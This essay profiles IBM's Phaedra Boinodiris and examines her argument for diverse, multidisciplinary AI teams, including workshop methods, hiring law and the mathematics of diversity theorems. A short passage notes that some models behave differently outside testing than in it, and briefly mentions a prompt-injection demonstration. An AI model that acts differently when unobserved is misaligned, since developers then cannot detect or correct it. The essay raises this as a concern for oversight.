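# Phaedra Boinodiris on multidisciplinary teams and diverse voices in building AI

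## Who Phaedra Boinodiris is and what she claims about AI teams

Phaedra Boinodiris is a technology consultant in North Carolina who leads the responsible AI practice at IBM Consulting. She argues that better code alone will not make AI trustworthy, because the hardest decisions concern data, purpose and fairness. She told interviewer Kate Bevan in the Infosys Knowledge Institute's *AI Interrogator* (2024) that a "teeny, tiny, homogeneous group of people" currently decides which data a model learns from. She wants data scientists to work with people who have different life experiences and people trained in fields such as law, psychology and anthropology.

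Suppose a supermarket chain ranks job applications with software that gives a lower score to anyone who has been out of work for more than a year. The rule does not mention sex, but more women than men leave work for a time to raise children, so more women receive lower scores. This is disparate impact, a worse outcome for one group than for another caused by a rule or system that looks neutral.

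A programmer could delete the rule in a minute, but deciding whether to delete it is harder. A store manager may know if a gap in employment predicts anything about stacking shelves, and a lawyer will know if the rule is legal. Somebody also has to decide what fair treatment of the applicants would be. The problem is sociotechnical, meaning that its solution depends on people, institutions and values as well as on technology. Trustworthy AI is AI that people have good reason to rely on because it is fair, explainable, robust and accountable. IBM uses "responsible AI" to mean much the same, and both terms appear on her page on the company's website, *Phaedra Boinodiris*.

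Fairness is Boinodiris's favorite example of why the social half of the problem comes first. She told Bevan that everyone agrees a model should be fair, but some people mean equality by that, some equity and some meritocracy. In the supermarket, equality might mean one rule for all applicants, equity an allowance for those who started at a disadvantage, and meritocracy a ranking on past achievement alone. Engineers can measure any of these once someone has chosen one, but their training gives them no special authority to make that choice.

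### From computer games to IBM

Her biographies date her work on inclusion in technology from 1999, when she and her sister, Ismini Boinodiris Roby, founded the website WomenGamers.com. A press release from the site, *WomenGamers.com and Southern Methodist University Present Women's Scholarship* (2004), puts the launch in July of that year. The sisters had taken computers apart and rebuilt them for fun as children, but they found the world of computer games uninviting, according to the N.C. Department of Natural and Cultural Resources (2019), so they built a place where women could review and discuss games. An early profile, *Will women playing games work for her?*, reported that after six months the business had taken in about $5,000 and had five full-time employees, who worked mostly for stock.

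Some years later, the sisters gave an interview to Technician, the student newspaper of North Carolina State University. Roby said the industry had narrowed its advertising to boys and young men until gaming felt like a boys' club, and that it was hard to call yourself a gamer in a room with one other woman and hundreds of men. Boinodiris described the result for employers, in an early outline of her later argument about AI teams. When gaming executives decided they wanted to sell to women, they looked among their own staff for someone who could help and found nobody.

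The 2004 scholarship helped women pay for a $37,000, 18-month course in game development at the Guildhall, a school at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. Game companies were to provide the money. Later biographies have exaggerated this. The Kenan Institute's *Phaedra Boinodiris* credits her with the first national scholarship program for women seeking degrees in game design, but the 2004 press release claims only the first industry-funded scholarship for women at the Guildhall, where the course led to a certificate. The wording in her Infosys biography, "one of the first in the United States", is safer.

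At IBM she set up the company's first program in serious games, which are games for training and simulation, and its first program for schools. Games also led her to AI, through the question of what keeps a player engaged. She told Bevan that she then began to notice news stories about well-meaning organizations whose AI had harmed people. She studied AI ethics and worked with IBM's leadership to set up consulting services on the subject. eSpeakers' *Phaedra Boinodiris*, a profile for event organizers, dates the practice to 2019 and names her as its founder. KMWorld's *Phaedra Boinodiris*, from a conference on knowledge management, uses "co-founded", which fits her own account better. KMWorld's *Agenda* for November 2026 still lists her as IBM Consulting's global leader for responsible AI, giving a workshop on AI ethics, and as a 2026 Women in AI honoree.

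Her partner in that workshop was Beth Rudden, a former IBM distinguished engineer who now runs a software company, Bast AI. The two wrote *AI for the Rest of Us*, a short book for general readers published in May 2023 (Boinodiris, 2023). Its premise is that schools do not teach, and customers do not demand, the qualities that would make AI trustworthy, including accountability, explainability and kindness.

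In March 2025 Rudden and Boinodiris looked back on their book in an essay of the same title, *AI for the Rest of Us*. They repeated that the culture needed to build AI responsibly includes multidisciplinary teams and diverse leadership, and they asked for firefighters, nurses and teachers to take part. They called for a billion more AI-literate people. They also warned that a system can be "lawful but awful", citing biased hiring tools, so complying with the law is only a minimum.

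The essay offers less proof. For the idea that "skewed teams make skewed AI", it cites the sociologist Rosabeth Moss Kanter, writing in 1977. Kanter studied men and women in a large corporation, and Rudden and Boinodiris themselves extend her work to the behavior of software. Their one success story is a project at Maryville University, built by Rudden's company, Bast AI. They write that it brought a better return because the builders worked with educators as well as coders, but they give no figures.

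Boinodiris has also been involved in public policy since 2025, when Governor Josh Stein of North Carolina appointed her to his AI Leadership Council. Stein created the council by executive order on September 2 of that year to advise him and state agencies on AI strategy, policy and training, according to the N.C. Department of Information Technology's *AI Leadership Council*. The membership list from the N.C. Department of Information Technology (2025) also lists state legislators, a consumer-protection lawyer, a consultant from the schools department and the chief technology officer of the software company SAS. The council has since drawn up a statewide roadmap with recommendations on governance, ethics and AI literacy.

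### Who learns that they do not belong

Boinodiris's work in both games and AI reflects the idea that people stay away from a field when they learn early that it is for somebody else, and that the field then lacks what they know. In games, they learned this from advertising and from rooms full of men. In AI, Boinodiris thinks they learn it from where universities teach the subject. AI courses are usually in schools of engineering, so the students who sign up already see themselves as future computer scientists or data scientists. Others who ought to have "a seat at the table", her usual phrase, conclude that the subject is not for them.

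She gave the fullest version of this in April 2025 to Kimberly Nevala, host of the podcast Pondering AI, in the episode *AI Literacy for All with Phaedra Boinodiris* (2025). She described damage on both sides. Engineers skip the humanities and go on to build models without any grasp of disparate impact, and people who know the field where a system will operate do not realize that the builders need them. She had seen the second problem among officers and social workers at a client, a large police department.

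The parallel with games has limits. The case for women in game studios was partly about sales. The 2004 press release cited an industry survey in which 39% of players were women as a reason for studios to hire accordingly. A studio that misjudges its customers loses money, so it has a reason to learn. An applicant whom a supermarket's ranking program wrongly puts at the bottom is not the customer for that software, and she may never find out what happened. The market therefore corrects mistakes less well in AI, which strengthens the case for deliberately bringing in the people affected.

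A second difference is that WomenGamers.com was about one demographic group, while Boinodiris wants AI teams to vary in gender, ethnicity, neurodiversity and life experience, and also in professional training. She usually doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of variety, but a team could have one without the other. Women and men from five continents might all have computer science degrees, and a lawyer, a nurse and a statistician might all have grown up in the same neighborhood. Evidence that one kind of variety is valuable therefore doesn't necessarily show that the other is.

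The story of exclusion could be meant to support a claim about fairness or a claim about product quality. If talented people stay out of a field because they feel unwelcome, that is unfair to them whatever the effect on the product. Whether the product would be better with them is a separate, factual question.

### AI in the civics class

Her remedy starts in school. In *AI ethics and governance in 2025*, a question-and-answer piece for IBM, Boinodiris (2024) named literacy as the most important ethical issue for AI in the coming year. She does not mean more programming lessons. On Pondering AI she said that well over 70% of the effort of building a model goes into choosing data, and that people wrongly think it is all coding. She gave no source for the figure, and the true share must vary considerably between a small predictive model and a large chatbot. Her point holds as long as the choice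 of data matters greatly and requires more than technical skill.

Boinodiris's favorite definition of data is "an artifact of the human experience". People produce it or build the machines that produce it, so it carries their biases. An AI-literate person therefore asks where the data came from, whether the people in it gave consent, whether it represents the people the system will serve, and whether someone who knows the field thinks it is the right data. They also ask who is accountable for the finished system, how it compares with a human doing the same task, and when someone last audited it and for what. Boinodiris calls this "holistic" literacy. When Nevala asked whether such teaching should help people work with AI or understand how it works, Boinodiris said it should do both, but she put understanding first because nobody can use a tool critically without knowing its limits.

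She therefore proposes teaching AI in civics classes as well as in computer science. Civics is a good fit because asking who gains power from a technology, and who answers for its mistakes, is similar to what pupils already ask about governments. A civics class also reaches children who aren't interested in computers. At universities, she wants the school of engineering to work with the schools of government and philosophy. Museums and libraries could teach adults who have left formal education.

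She co-founded a nonprofit, the Future World Alliance, to develop teaching on AI ethics for schools. In sessions with middle and high school pupils, she uses games to introduce algorithmic bias, and she has asked Girl Scouts for examples of AI output they found unfair. The Alliance's events for teachers also cover practical work with AI. It advertises *What we learned from our AI-Empowered Hackathon* as a session on short competitions in which students build things with generative AI and pitch them, with responsible use as one of several aims. Another event, *Teaching the AI-Native Generation*, is advertised as taking learners beyond writing prompts to interpretation and critical thinking.

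Nevala asked whether the separation of disciplines at university explains why companies lack philosophers and linguists on their AI projects, and Boinodiris replied "100%". That seems too strong. Nevala herself had suggested that companies may not be motivated to hire such people, and a company in a hurry could leave them out even if all its engineers had studied sociology. Literate citizens can ask who is accountable for a system, which is useful, but the employer still decides who joins the team and whether anyone listens to them.

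### The "red herring" remark

Bevan ended the April 2024 interview by asking whether AI is going to kill us all. Boinodiris called that "a red herring". She did not expect killer machines like Skynet or the Terminator. She said the far more obvious danger was "simply our own fallibility", made worse by the public's ignorance of how AI systems are made.

Those who take loss of control seriously, meaning the prospect that AI systems act in ways their makers can no longer correct, can answer their critics without appealing to a Terminator scenario. Developers judge a system largely by how it behaves in tests. If it behaves differently in use, they find out late, and the delay does more harm as the system does more without supervision. Such differences in behavior are no longer only theoretical. UW Information School's *Alum leads Microsoft's efforts to 'get it right' on AI safety* (2026), a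 profile published in September, opens by observing that some models are beginning to behave unpredictably outside their testing environments as they grow more capable. This is far from extinction, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole subject is a distraction.

Human fallibility and loss of control also overlap as concerns. If people lose control of an AI system, the likely causes include human failings such as a badly chosen goal, a test that missed something or a manager who ignored a warning. Boinodiris's remark counters the risk as films portray it, but it doesn't rule out losing control in this way.

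She has moved some way toward it. In their 2025 essay, Rudden and Boinodiris warned that AI agents, systems that take actions on someone's behalf, could amplify biases or make irresponsible decisions if nobody sets safeguards. On Pondering AI, she worried that agents leave fewer humans in a position to oversee them. She told the KMWorld conference in November 2025 that "with greater autonomy comes greater risk" and demonstrated prompt injection, a way of slipping a model instructions that make it misbehave. Enterprise AI World's *Understanding the Ethical Risks Associated with Different Types of AI* reports the talk. She neither withdrew nor repeated her 2024 remark in any of these places, and the announced topics of her 2026 workshop were ethics, standards and company guidelines. Her account of the technology has changed, but her answer is still governance by named people with a budget and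 the power to act.

A broader team would help with only part of this. A social worker may well notice that a model treats certain families unfairly, but an organization needs model-testing specialists to find out whether a model acts differently when nobody is testing it.

### An interested party

Boinodiris sells advice on this subject. An author biography on Techstrong.ai, *Phaedra Boinodiris*, describes her as an adviser who helps senior executives "scale AI responsibly", and her practice trains clients' staff in the methods she recommends. Her employer, IBM, sells software for the same purpose. *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™* (Ashoori and Byrd, 2026) announced in June that the research firm Gartner had placed IBM among the leaders in that market. Boinodiris often says that people underestimate how hard it is to get AI right, a problem that IBM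 sells help with. On Pondering AI she added a business case, again without naming a source, saying that 85% of AI projects fail and that distrust of the models is one of the three reasons.

She applies a strict standard to others in this position. She told Bevan of the concern that a chief technology officer who also governs the company's AI is a fox watching the henhouse, since the job rewards him for something else. The same caution is fair toward a consultant. Readers have reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell, though this doesn't show that she is wrong. Her concern about who gets left out of technology also predates the IBM practice by about twenty years.

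## Choosing a multidisciplinary AI team and putting it to work

Boinodiris usually names three groups together as missing from AI teams. They are people trained in disciplines other than computing, people with different lived experience, and people from affected communities. Lived experience means what a person knows from having been, say, disabled or new to a country. Affected communities are the people whom a system's decisions touch, whether or not they use it.

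One person can belong to all three groups, but there is a different reason for including each. A psychologist has methods for finding out whether people trust a program too much. Lived experience can lead someone to try something nobody else thought of. In her interview for the Infosys Knowledge Institute, Boinodiris described a girl from Nepal who had asked an image generator to paint two children in her mountain village. The mountains came out beautifully, but the children had blond hair and blue eyes. Any engineer would have noticed the mistake, but one in California might never have asked for that picture. Affected communities also have a stake in what the software does. A job applicant has an interest in how a supermarket's software ranks her, even if she can't help make it more accurate.

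The questions about data that Boinodiris wants every AI-literate person to ask are also for the team, and she adds one about the system's user. Here are the questions, with people who could help answer them and examples from the imaginary supermarket.

| Question | Who could help to answer it | In the supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data represent the people the system will serve? | A statistician, and people from groups that the data may leave out | Do the past applicants include enough parents returning to work? |
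| Did the people in the data consent? | A lawyer, and the people themselves | Did earlier applicants agree that software could learn from their forms? |
| Is it the right data for the problem? | A domain expert, someone who knows the field where the system will operate | Do managers' old ratings reflect good work, or who got on with the manager? |
| Does the system empower the person who uses it? | A psychologist, a designer and the user | Can a store manager overrule the ranking, and does she ever do it? |

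The roles depend on each other. A statistician can count the applicants who took time out of work, but somebody first has to tell her that such gaps matter. Judging by Boinodiris's account, the last question took IBM the most organizing. The company set up a guild of designers to study what working with AI is like.

### How homogeneous is the group?

Published figures allow a partial check of her remark about a "teeny, tiny, homogeneous group" choosing the data. Women made up 26% of Americans hired into jobs requiring AI skills in 2025, compared with 50% for other jobs, according to LinkedIn data reported by Burleigh (2026) in *Women only accounted for 26% of hires in jobs with AI skills*. Their share was 18% among "members of technical staff", a title that AI labs often give to the people who build models.

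Those who already work in the field are a little more mixed. WomenTech Network, citing Stanford's AI Index, puts women at 34.3% of American AI professionals on LinkedIn. Carrier Management (2026) reported that across 27 countries, women hold 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other companies. The workforce is mostly male, but calling it "homogeneous" overstates the imbalance.

The evidence on geography supports her better. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), an audit of training datasets, found that the datasets' creators were heavily concentrated in the United States, China and Western Europe. For text, the concentration score was 0.92 on a scale from 0 (an even spread) to 1 (a single place produces everything). Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026), in *AtlasNLP*, catalogued more than 13,000 records of language datasets from research papers. In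 39 of the 62 countries with enough records to compare, institutions abroad had produced most of the datasets about the country. Both projects tracked where creators work rather than where they come from, so a Nigerian researcher at an American university counts as American.

Research datasets also differ from the data used to train the most powerful commercial models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose even the size of the training datasets for several of their largest systems, so outsiders can't count the people who choose that data. None of these figures cover professional training either, so they don't show how many lawyers or anthropologists work on AI teams, which is the part of her claim that matters most for a multidisciplinary team.

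### Hiring by discipline or by demographic target

An organization that wants a broader team can list the knowledge a project lacks and look for people who have it, or it can set a target for the share of women or ethnic minorities. A target is easy to measure and directly changes who is on the team, but it doesn't specify what anyone should know. Recruiting by discipline fits the questions in the table better, although it doesn't guarantee varied backgrounds.

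In the United States the choice also has legal consequences, and Boinodiris's own employer became the first big example. On April 10, 2026, the government announced that IBM would pay $17,077,043 to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the government out of money. Federal contractors promise not to discriminate, and the government argued that IBM had broken that promise. The Department of Justice's *IBM Pays $17 Million to Resolve Allegations of Discrimination* sets out four alleged practices:

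- IBM tied bonuses to demographic targets through a "diversity modifier".
- It altered interview criteria by race or sex, using "diverse interview slates".
- It set race and sex goals for business units and took race and sex into account in employment decisions to meet them.
- It restricted some training, mentoring and leadership programs by race or sex.

IBM denied these allegations, and no court ruled on them. The company said it settled to avoid the delay and expense of litigation, according to Government Executive's *IBM agrees to pay $17.1M in first big test*. In HR Brew's *IBM agrees to pay $17 million to settle first False Claims Act* (2026), David Glasgow, a specialist in diversity law at New York University, saw the case as a sign of how much power the administration has over contractors. A former IBM consultant had made similar allegations in a private lawsuit, which settled on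 undisclosed terms in mid-2025, according to Mayer Brown's *DOJ Secures First False Claims Act Settlement Targeting “Illegal DEI”* (2026).

The government did not challenge outreach to diverse pools of candidates, training open to all staff, employee resource groups, workforce statistics or aspirational statements, according to National Law Review's *What Does IBM’s $17 Million FCA Settlement Portend for Government Contractors* (2026). It also did not object to teams that mix professions. The allegations concerned how IBM hired, paid and trained its employees, and the department's announcement does not mention Boinodiris or her advice to clients.

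Justice Department guidance issued in July 2025 is more relevant to her method. In the White House memorandum *Eliminating Funding of Unlawful Discrimination*, Vought (2025) told federal agencies to follow the guidance. It lists "lived experience" among the neutral-sounding criteria that may be unlawful if an employer uses them as a stand-in for race or sex. It suggests, but does not require, that employers select for specific skills such as language proficiency.

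This is sensible advice for many purposes anyway. A hospital that wants a speech program for Spanish-speaking patients needs someone with fluent Spanish and experience in a clinic, and "a diverse background" describes that person poorly. But no certificate shows that someone knows how a timed test feels to an autistic child. Boinodiris's teams have sought that kind of knowledge by consulting communities, which usually have less power over the product than an employee would.

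### The workshop, step by step

Boinodiris doesn't think people learn to work this way from books or videos. Her teams put a client's staff into mixed groups and give them a use case the client cares about. They use design thinking, an approach that starts from what people need and works back to the technology. She explained the steps on Pondering AI, where she also described a Californian company that wanted to use AI to make school assessments fairer. Ordinary tests disadvantage children who are neurodivergent, come from another culture or don't speak English as their first language.

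The groups begin by asking whether the use case serves the organization's mission or strategy. The school company's project presumably did, since its purpose was to reduce unfairness. A proposal to rank schools for advertisers would have been harder to justify. Asking this first is useful mainly because the organization can still drop the idea before spending much money on it.

Next, the team lists the system's effects, which Boinodiris separates into the primary intent, secondary benefits and unintended effects that could be harmful. In a school, the primary intent might be to find out what a child can do, and a secondary benefit might be that teachers notice sooner who needs help. An unintended effect might be that the software mistakes unusual phrasing for a lack of understanding, and so repeats the unfairness it was supposed to remove.

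The organization uses the harms to identify the values it wants the system to reflect. The school project's team called these "student-centric values" and included kindness among them. Boinodiris admitted that kindness sounds odd as an instruction to a software architect. The team therefore asked neurodivergent people, and people whose first language was not English, what they would want to see in a kind assessment.

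The groups then turn each value into requirements. Boinodiris uses "functional" for what the model itself must do and "non-functional" for what the systems around it must do. (Software engineers usually use "non-functional" for qualities such as speed and security.) A functional requirement for kindness could be that the program lets a child answer aloud instead of in writing, or explains a mistake without comparing her to her classmates. A non-functional one could be that a teacher reviews any very low score before the child sees it.

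Finally, the team considers what to demand of vendors, because many organizations buy their models. Boinodiris asks what a principle means to the person buying a model on your behalf, given how risky the use is. A school district, for example, could ask for separate error rates for children who are still learning English and for the right to run its own audit, rather than accept a general assurance that the product is kind.

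The method is useful because it makes vague values specific enough to argue about, but it doesn't settle the argument. One parent may think it kind to tell a child plainly that she is behind in reading, another may think it cruel, and somebody will have to choose between them. Boinodiris said that all of these engagements lead to meaningful changes, but she didn't say what the school company changed or how its pupils fared.

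She gave more detail about a project for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, which was testing whether AI could turn job seekers' past experience into digital credentials. Tyszko and Boinodiris (2023) report that eight teams worked with four personas, or imagined users: a caregiver, a ride-share driver, a soldier and an incarcerated person. The teams looked for problems such as bias, loss of privacy and trouble for people with little English or computer experience. The foundation's principles were safety, accountability, fairness and efficacy.

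Personas take little effort to create and can stop a team from designing only for people like themselves. But an imagined prisoner can't object to the team's ideas as a real one might, for example by pointing out that he can't get online to check the credential or that he doesn't want an employer to know where he earned it. Tyszko and Boinodiris write that the participants had a wide range of life experience but don't say whether any had been in prison.

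The exercise can also show domain experts how they can contribute. At a large police department that Boinodiris advised, officers and social workers saw that AI concerned them too once they had to define what fairness or safety would require of a system in their own field. They knew things the programmers didn't. A social worker may know, for example, that a family with many visits on file has often asked for help, so the number of visits is a bad measure of danger.

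The affected community, though, consists of the people whom police officers stop, search or protect. Their interests differ from the officers', and they may disagree with them about what counts as an error. Boinodiris mentioned officers and social workers in this account but no residents. A department could run an excellent workshop for its staff and still leave out the people with the most to lose.

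### Who answers for the outcome

Boinodiris regularly asks organizations who is accountable for equitable outcomes from AI. She told Bevan that she typically gets one of three answers. The first is "We don't use AI", which she calls "baloney" because somebody on the staff surely does. The second is "No one". The third is "Everyone", which also worries her because not everyone has the power to audit a model or shut down a project.

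If advising is separate from deciding, Boinodiris can object to "everyone" and still hold that we all need a seat at the table. Many people can contribute to a judgment about a system, but a few named people have to answer for it, and she wants them to have what she calls a "funded mandate".

The people who hold this job must get colleagues to agree on the values the models should reflect, keep up with new regulations, and teach staff how to audit and buy models. They must also keep an inventory of every model the organization has built or bought, because staff can't audit models they don't know about. Boinodiris has seen more companies give this responsibility to their chief information security officers. She thinks these officers may have the right mindset from their work on privacy and security, but discrimination is new to them.

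A center of excellence, a group inside an organization that trains staff and advises on a subject, can spread the work more widely. In an article on its website, IBM describes its own center for trustworthy AI, which offers classes and self-guided courses and puts staff from different countries and professions together on real projects. The company opened it to anyone interested because it worried that a group of distinguished engineers would intimidate everyone else. Leading Authorities, a speakers' agency, advertises a talk by Boinodiris on how to set up such a center. The aim is a pool of "ambassadors" who act as point people across the business and needn't be experts. Ambassadors who spot a problem still need someone with the authority to act on it.

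This authority matters more with AI agents because, as Boinodiris pointed out, an agent may take another model's output as its input. A supermarket manager who reads a ranked list of applicants may wonder why so few mothers are near the top. If an agent reads the list, rejects the bottom half and sends the emails, no one will notice the pattern unless they look for it. An inventory of agents should therefore record which model each one runs on, what it is allowed to do and where its outputs go.

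### How participation fails

Many organizations use algorithmic impact assessments, forms on which a model's owner describes its risks before launch. IBM writes that owners rarely complete them thoughtfully, because most don't know how to evaluate the risks. Owners often ask how a model could be unfair if it collects no personally identifiable information, but the supermarket's rule on employment gaps can cause disparate impact without using anyone's name. If a company has many completed assessments and none of them ever changed a project, its staff are probably treating them as a formality.

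IBM's remedy is to have people with widely varying experience discuss the risks together. This should help when nobody has noticed a problem, but people who do notice one may be unable to fix it. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* (2025), a review of research on how organizations put their principles into effect, discusses a 2023 study of software engineers by Widder and colleagues. The engineers could already identify a wide range of ethical concerns, even without a checklist, but they lacked the power to resolve them. Some kept quiet because they couldn't afford to lose their income, feared being blacklisted or needed the job for a visa. Hierarchical workplaces discouraged people from speaking up, and friendly workplaces discouraged some people too.

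A broader team isn't enough if the engineers already see problems they can't get fixed, because a social worker who sees more problems will only add to the list. Ruster also reports a study by Madaio and colleagues, which found that fairness checklists can empower individuals to act but work best when they fit existing processes and the organization's culture supports them. People with authority over schedules and budgets have to create that culture.

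Outsiders have even less leverage than employees. If the school company had invited neurodivergent students only after it had chosen the scoring method and signed its contracts, the students could have influenced little beyond details such as button colors. One can check whether a consultation was genuine by asking when it took place, what the participants wanted and what the company changed as a result. A company that refused a request should at least be able to say who refused it and why.

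People who get onto a team may not stay. The nonprofit Partnership on AI interviewed women and members of minorities about why they leave AI teams. One participant was used to hearing "Oh, so you're not technical" from both men and women. Another had seen colleagues take credit for her work. A third left partly because her organization had stopped being interdisciplinary and wanted her to pick a single role. Managers made a big difference. After others talked over one participant in a meeting, her manager immediately messaged her to say she had made a great point. We can't learn from interviews like these how common such treatment is, but they do show how a company could hire a broad team and lose it within a few years. The loss wouldn't appear in the company's hiring figures, so it also needs to track who leaves.

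Boinodiris's answer is psychological safety, the confidence that one can raise a concern without suffering for it. On Pondering AI she said that those accountable for AI should collect concerns from users and the community and work out how to protect whistleblowers who fear for their jobs. This would help engineers who keep quiet out of fear, but it would do less for those whose managers ignore their concerns. Protection against dismissal also doesn't help pupils or job applicants, since they don't work there. They depend on the person with the funded mandate being willing to delay a launch when, for example, a fourteen-year-old pupil finds a problem with the test.

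## The mathematical argument that diverse groups predict better

IBM's article describing its center of excellence opens with a mathematical argument. Boinodiris wrote the article, according to a shorter version, GovTech's *The Importance of Diversity in AI Isn't Opinion, it's Math*. She claims that all predictive models, including AI, become more accurate when they draw on people with varied knowledge and backgrounds. She cites the diversity prediction theorem, which is about averaging people's guesses, and a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which is about people taking turns at a problem. Both concern cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem, make predictions or search for solutions.

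### Averaging several guesses

Suppose the supermarket asks three managers how many of its 100 new employees will still work there in a year. The true number, which turns out to be 50, is θ (theta). Each manager's prediction is s_i, and the average of the predictions is c. The theorem is:

(c − θ)² = average of (s_i − θ)² − average of (s_i − c)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the diversity of the predictions. "Diversity" here means only how widely the predictions spread around their average.

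The theorem can be proved by splitting each manager's error into two parts, s_i − θ = (s_i − c) + (c − θ). Squaring this gives (s_i − c)² + 2(s_i − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)². When this is averaged over all the managers, the middle term vanishes because the differences from the average, s_i − c, cancel out. The average of (s_i − θ)² therefore equals the average of (s_i − c)² plus (c − θ)², and rearranging gives the theorem.

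It holds for any set of numbers. Because diversity can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the individuals' average squared error. This helps a supermarket that doesn't know which manager forecasts best. But the result doesn't support the stronger conclusion in IBM's article that when a group's diversity is large, "the error of the crowd is small". Three possible groups of managers show why.

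| Predictions | Crowd's prediction | Average individual squared error | Diversity | Crowd's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 48, 62 | 50 | 82.67 | 82.67 | 0 |
| 52, 53, 54 | 53 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 9 |
| 40, 60, 80 | 60 | 366.67 | 266.67 | 100 |

The managers who guessed 40, 48 and 62 were all wrong, but their mistakes canceled out. Those who guessed 52, 53 and 54 had almost no diversity and did fairly well. The group with the most diversity did worst, because the guess of 80 added more to the average individual error than to the diversity.

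In *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), the mathematician Álvaro Romaniega gives an example with two predictors in which diversity more than triples and the crowd's squared error grows more than fortyfold. He also points out that reducing the average individual error always lowers the limit on how wrong the crowd can be, but increasing diversity doesn't. Romaniega criticizes Page for suggesting in a lecture that crowds go badly wrong only when their members think alike. He acknowledges that Page was more careful in a book, writing that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals.

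### Mistakes that people share

The theorem describes the errors in a set of guesses once the correct answer is known. Someone putting a team together needs to know in advance whose errors are likely to cancel out, which depends on how strongly those errors are correlated.

An unbiased predictor guesses too high as much as too low over many questions. If two unbiased predictors have errors with the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of the sum of their errors is σ² + σ² + 2ρσ². Averaging their predictions halves the summed error, which divides its variance by four, so the average prediction has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

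If ρ is 0.8, this comes to 0.9σ², so the second opinion removes only a tenth of the error. If ρ is 0.2, it comes to 0.6σ², and the second opinion removes four-tenths. This is the best mathematical support for Boinodiris's position. A lawyer and a data scientist may well make less similar mistakes than two data scientists from the same course, and the formula shows how much that could reduce the error.

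Averaging doesn't remove a bias that both people share. If each tends to guess 10 too high, so does their average, and its expected squared error is 100 plus σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Asking more managers won't help the supermarket if all of them think a gap in employment means that someone is unreliable. IBM's article quotes a warning that developers adapt almost all language systems from a few foundation models (large general-purpose models), and that the systems may inherit those models' biases. Ten products built on one such model could all be wrong in the same direction.

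The article also mentions that a wise crowd's members should not know one another's predictions. Boinodiris's workshops don't fully fit this condition, because participants work things out by talking. Discussion can spread useful knowledge, but it can also draw everyone toward the most confident person's guess. A workshop could get some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by having participants write down their estimates before they talk.

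### Taking turns at a problem

In Hong and Page's model, solvers search a set of possible solutions for the best one, rather than averaging their answers. They all agree on the value of each solution. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* explains that solvers can differ in their perspectives, which are ways of representing the possible solutions, and in their heuristics, which are ways of searching through them. When one solver gets stuck, another tries to improve on the solution the first one reached. The group stops when nobody can find a better one.

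Romaniega gives a small example with four solutions and three solvers. The table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point.

| Start | Value | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

If all four starting points are equally likely, Solver 1 reaches an average value of 0.75, and Solvers 2 and 3 reach 0.6875 each. Adding copies of Solver 1 doesn't change the average, because they all get stuck at b.

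Now let the two weaker solvers work together. From a, Solver 3 moves to b and Solver 2 moves on to c, where both get stuck. From b they also reach c, and from c and d they stay where they are. Their average is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 1)/4, or 0.8125, so they beat any number of copies of the best solver. (Romaniega writes that a group without Solver 1 can't outperform it here, but his own table shows that it can.)

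Hong and Page proved that, under their assumptions, there are group sizes at which a randomly chosen group outperforms an equally large group of the best individual solvers. Boinodiris's article describes this as groups of "low-ability" problem solvers beating groups of high-ability ones, but in slides explaining the result, Page (2021) notes that the problem solvers "must all be smart".

### Clones and built-in conclusions

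The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial and irrelevant to hiring. She explained the proof with a die whose six faces each represent a solver, with Solver 1 the best. A random group chosen by throwing the die 50 times will almost certainly include all six solvers. The best 50 solvers from 10,000 throws will almost certainly all be copies of Solver 1.

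By assumption, the six solvers together always find the best solution, Solver 1 alone sometimes fails, and 50 copies of Solver 1 do no better than one. The random group therefore does better than the 50 copies, which is hardly surprising because it contains Solver 1 and the other five. An employer can't hire 50 copies of an applicant, and real people with similar skills would divide up the work. Thompson wrote that ten copies of one algorithm would paint the same wall of a house ten times, but ten people probably wouldn't.

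Popular accounts make it easy to overlook that the best group in the theorem consists of clones of one person. Page's slides illustrate that group with six different people whose scores range from 132 to 140.

Romaniega proved a theorem with the opposite conclusion. He let one member of the diverse group make things worse in one situation, and he allowed disagreements, in which one member undoes another's change and the group gets stuck. The less diverse group, whose members never made anything worse, then did better. He uses the theorem to show that which group does better depends on the choice of assumptions, and he doesn't claim that it tells us anything about society.

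Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem, in which two solutions have equal value and the solvers can move between them forever without reaching the best one. Page replied in a 2015 letter that his theorem requires some solvers to be able to find a *better* solution, which rules this case out. The economist Daniel Kuehn argued in 2017 that a simple rule for breaking ties would be enough, since shoppers manage to finish shopping even when they can't choose between two items. Romaniega showed that this repair fails, because a rule for choosing between two mediocre solutions doesn't lead anyone to the best one. Page's condition does correct the theorem, although Romaniega says that Page's book states the condition differently. But it also makes it even more obvious that the random group will succeed.

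### Diversity or randomness?

Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation, which doesn't depend on clones. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a ring and gave each a random value. Each solver had three step lengths between 1 and 20, such as 4, 12 and 13, and moved ahead by one of them whenever that led to a higher value. Of the 6,840 possible solvers, ten chosen at random did better as a group than the ten best.

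Thompson reproduced this result but doubted that diversity was the cause. Hong and Page had measured the diversity of two solvers by comparing their lists position by position. When Thompson assembled groups with the highest possible diversity on this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew.

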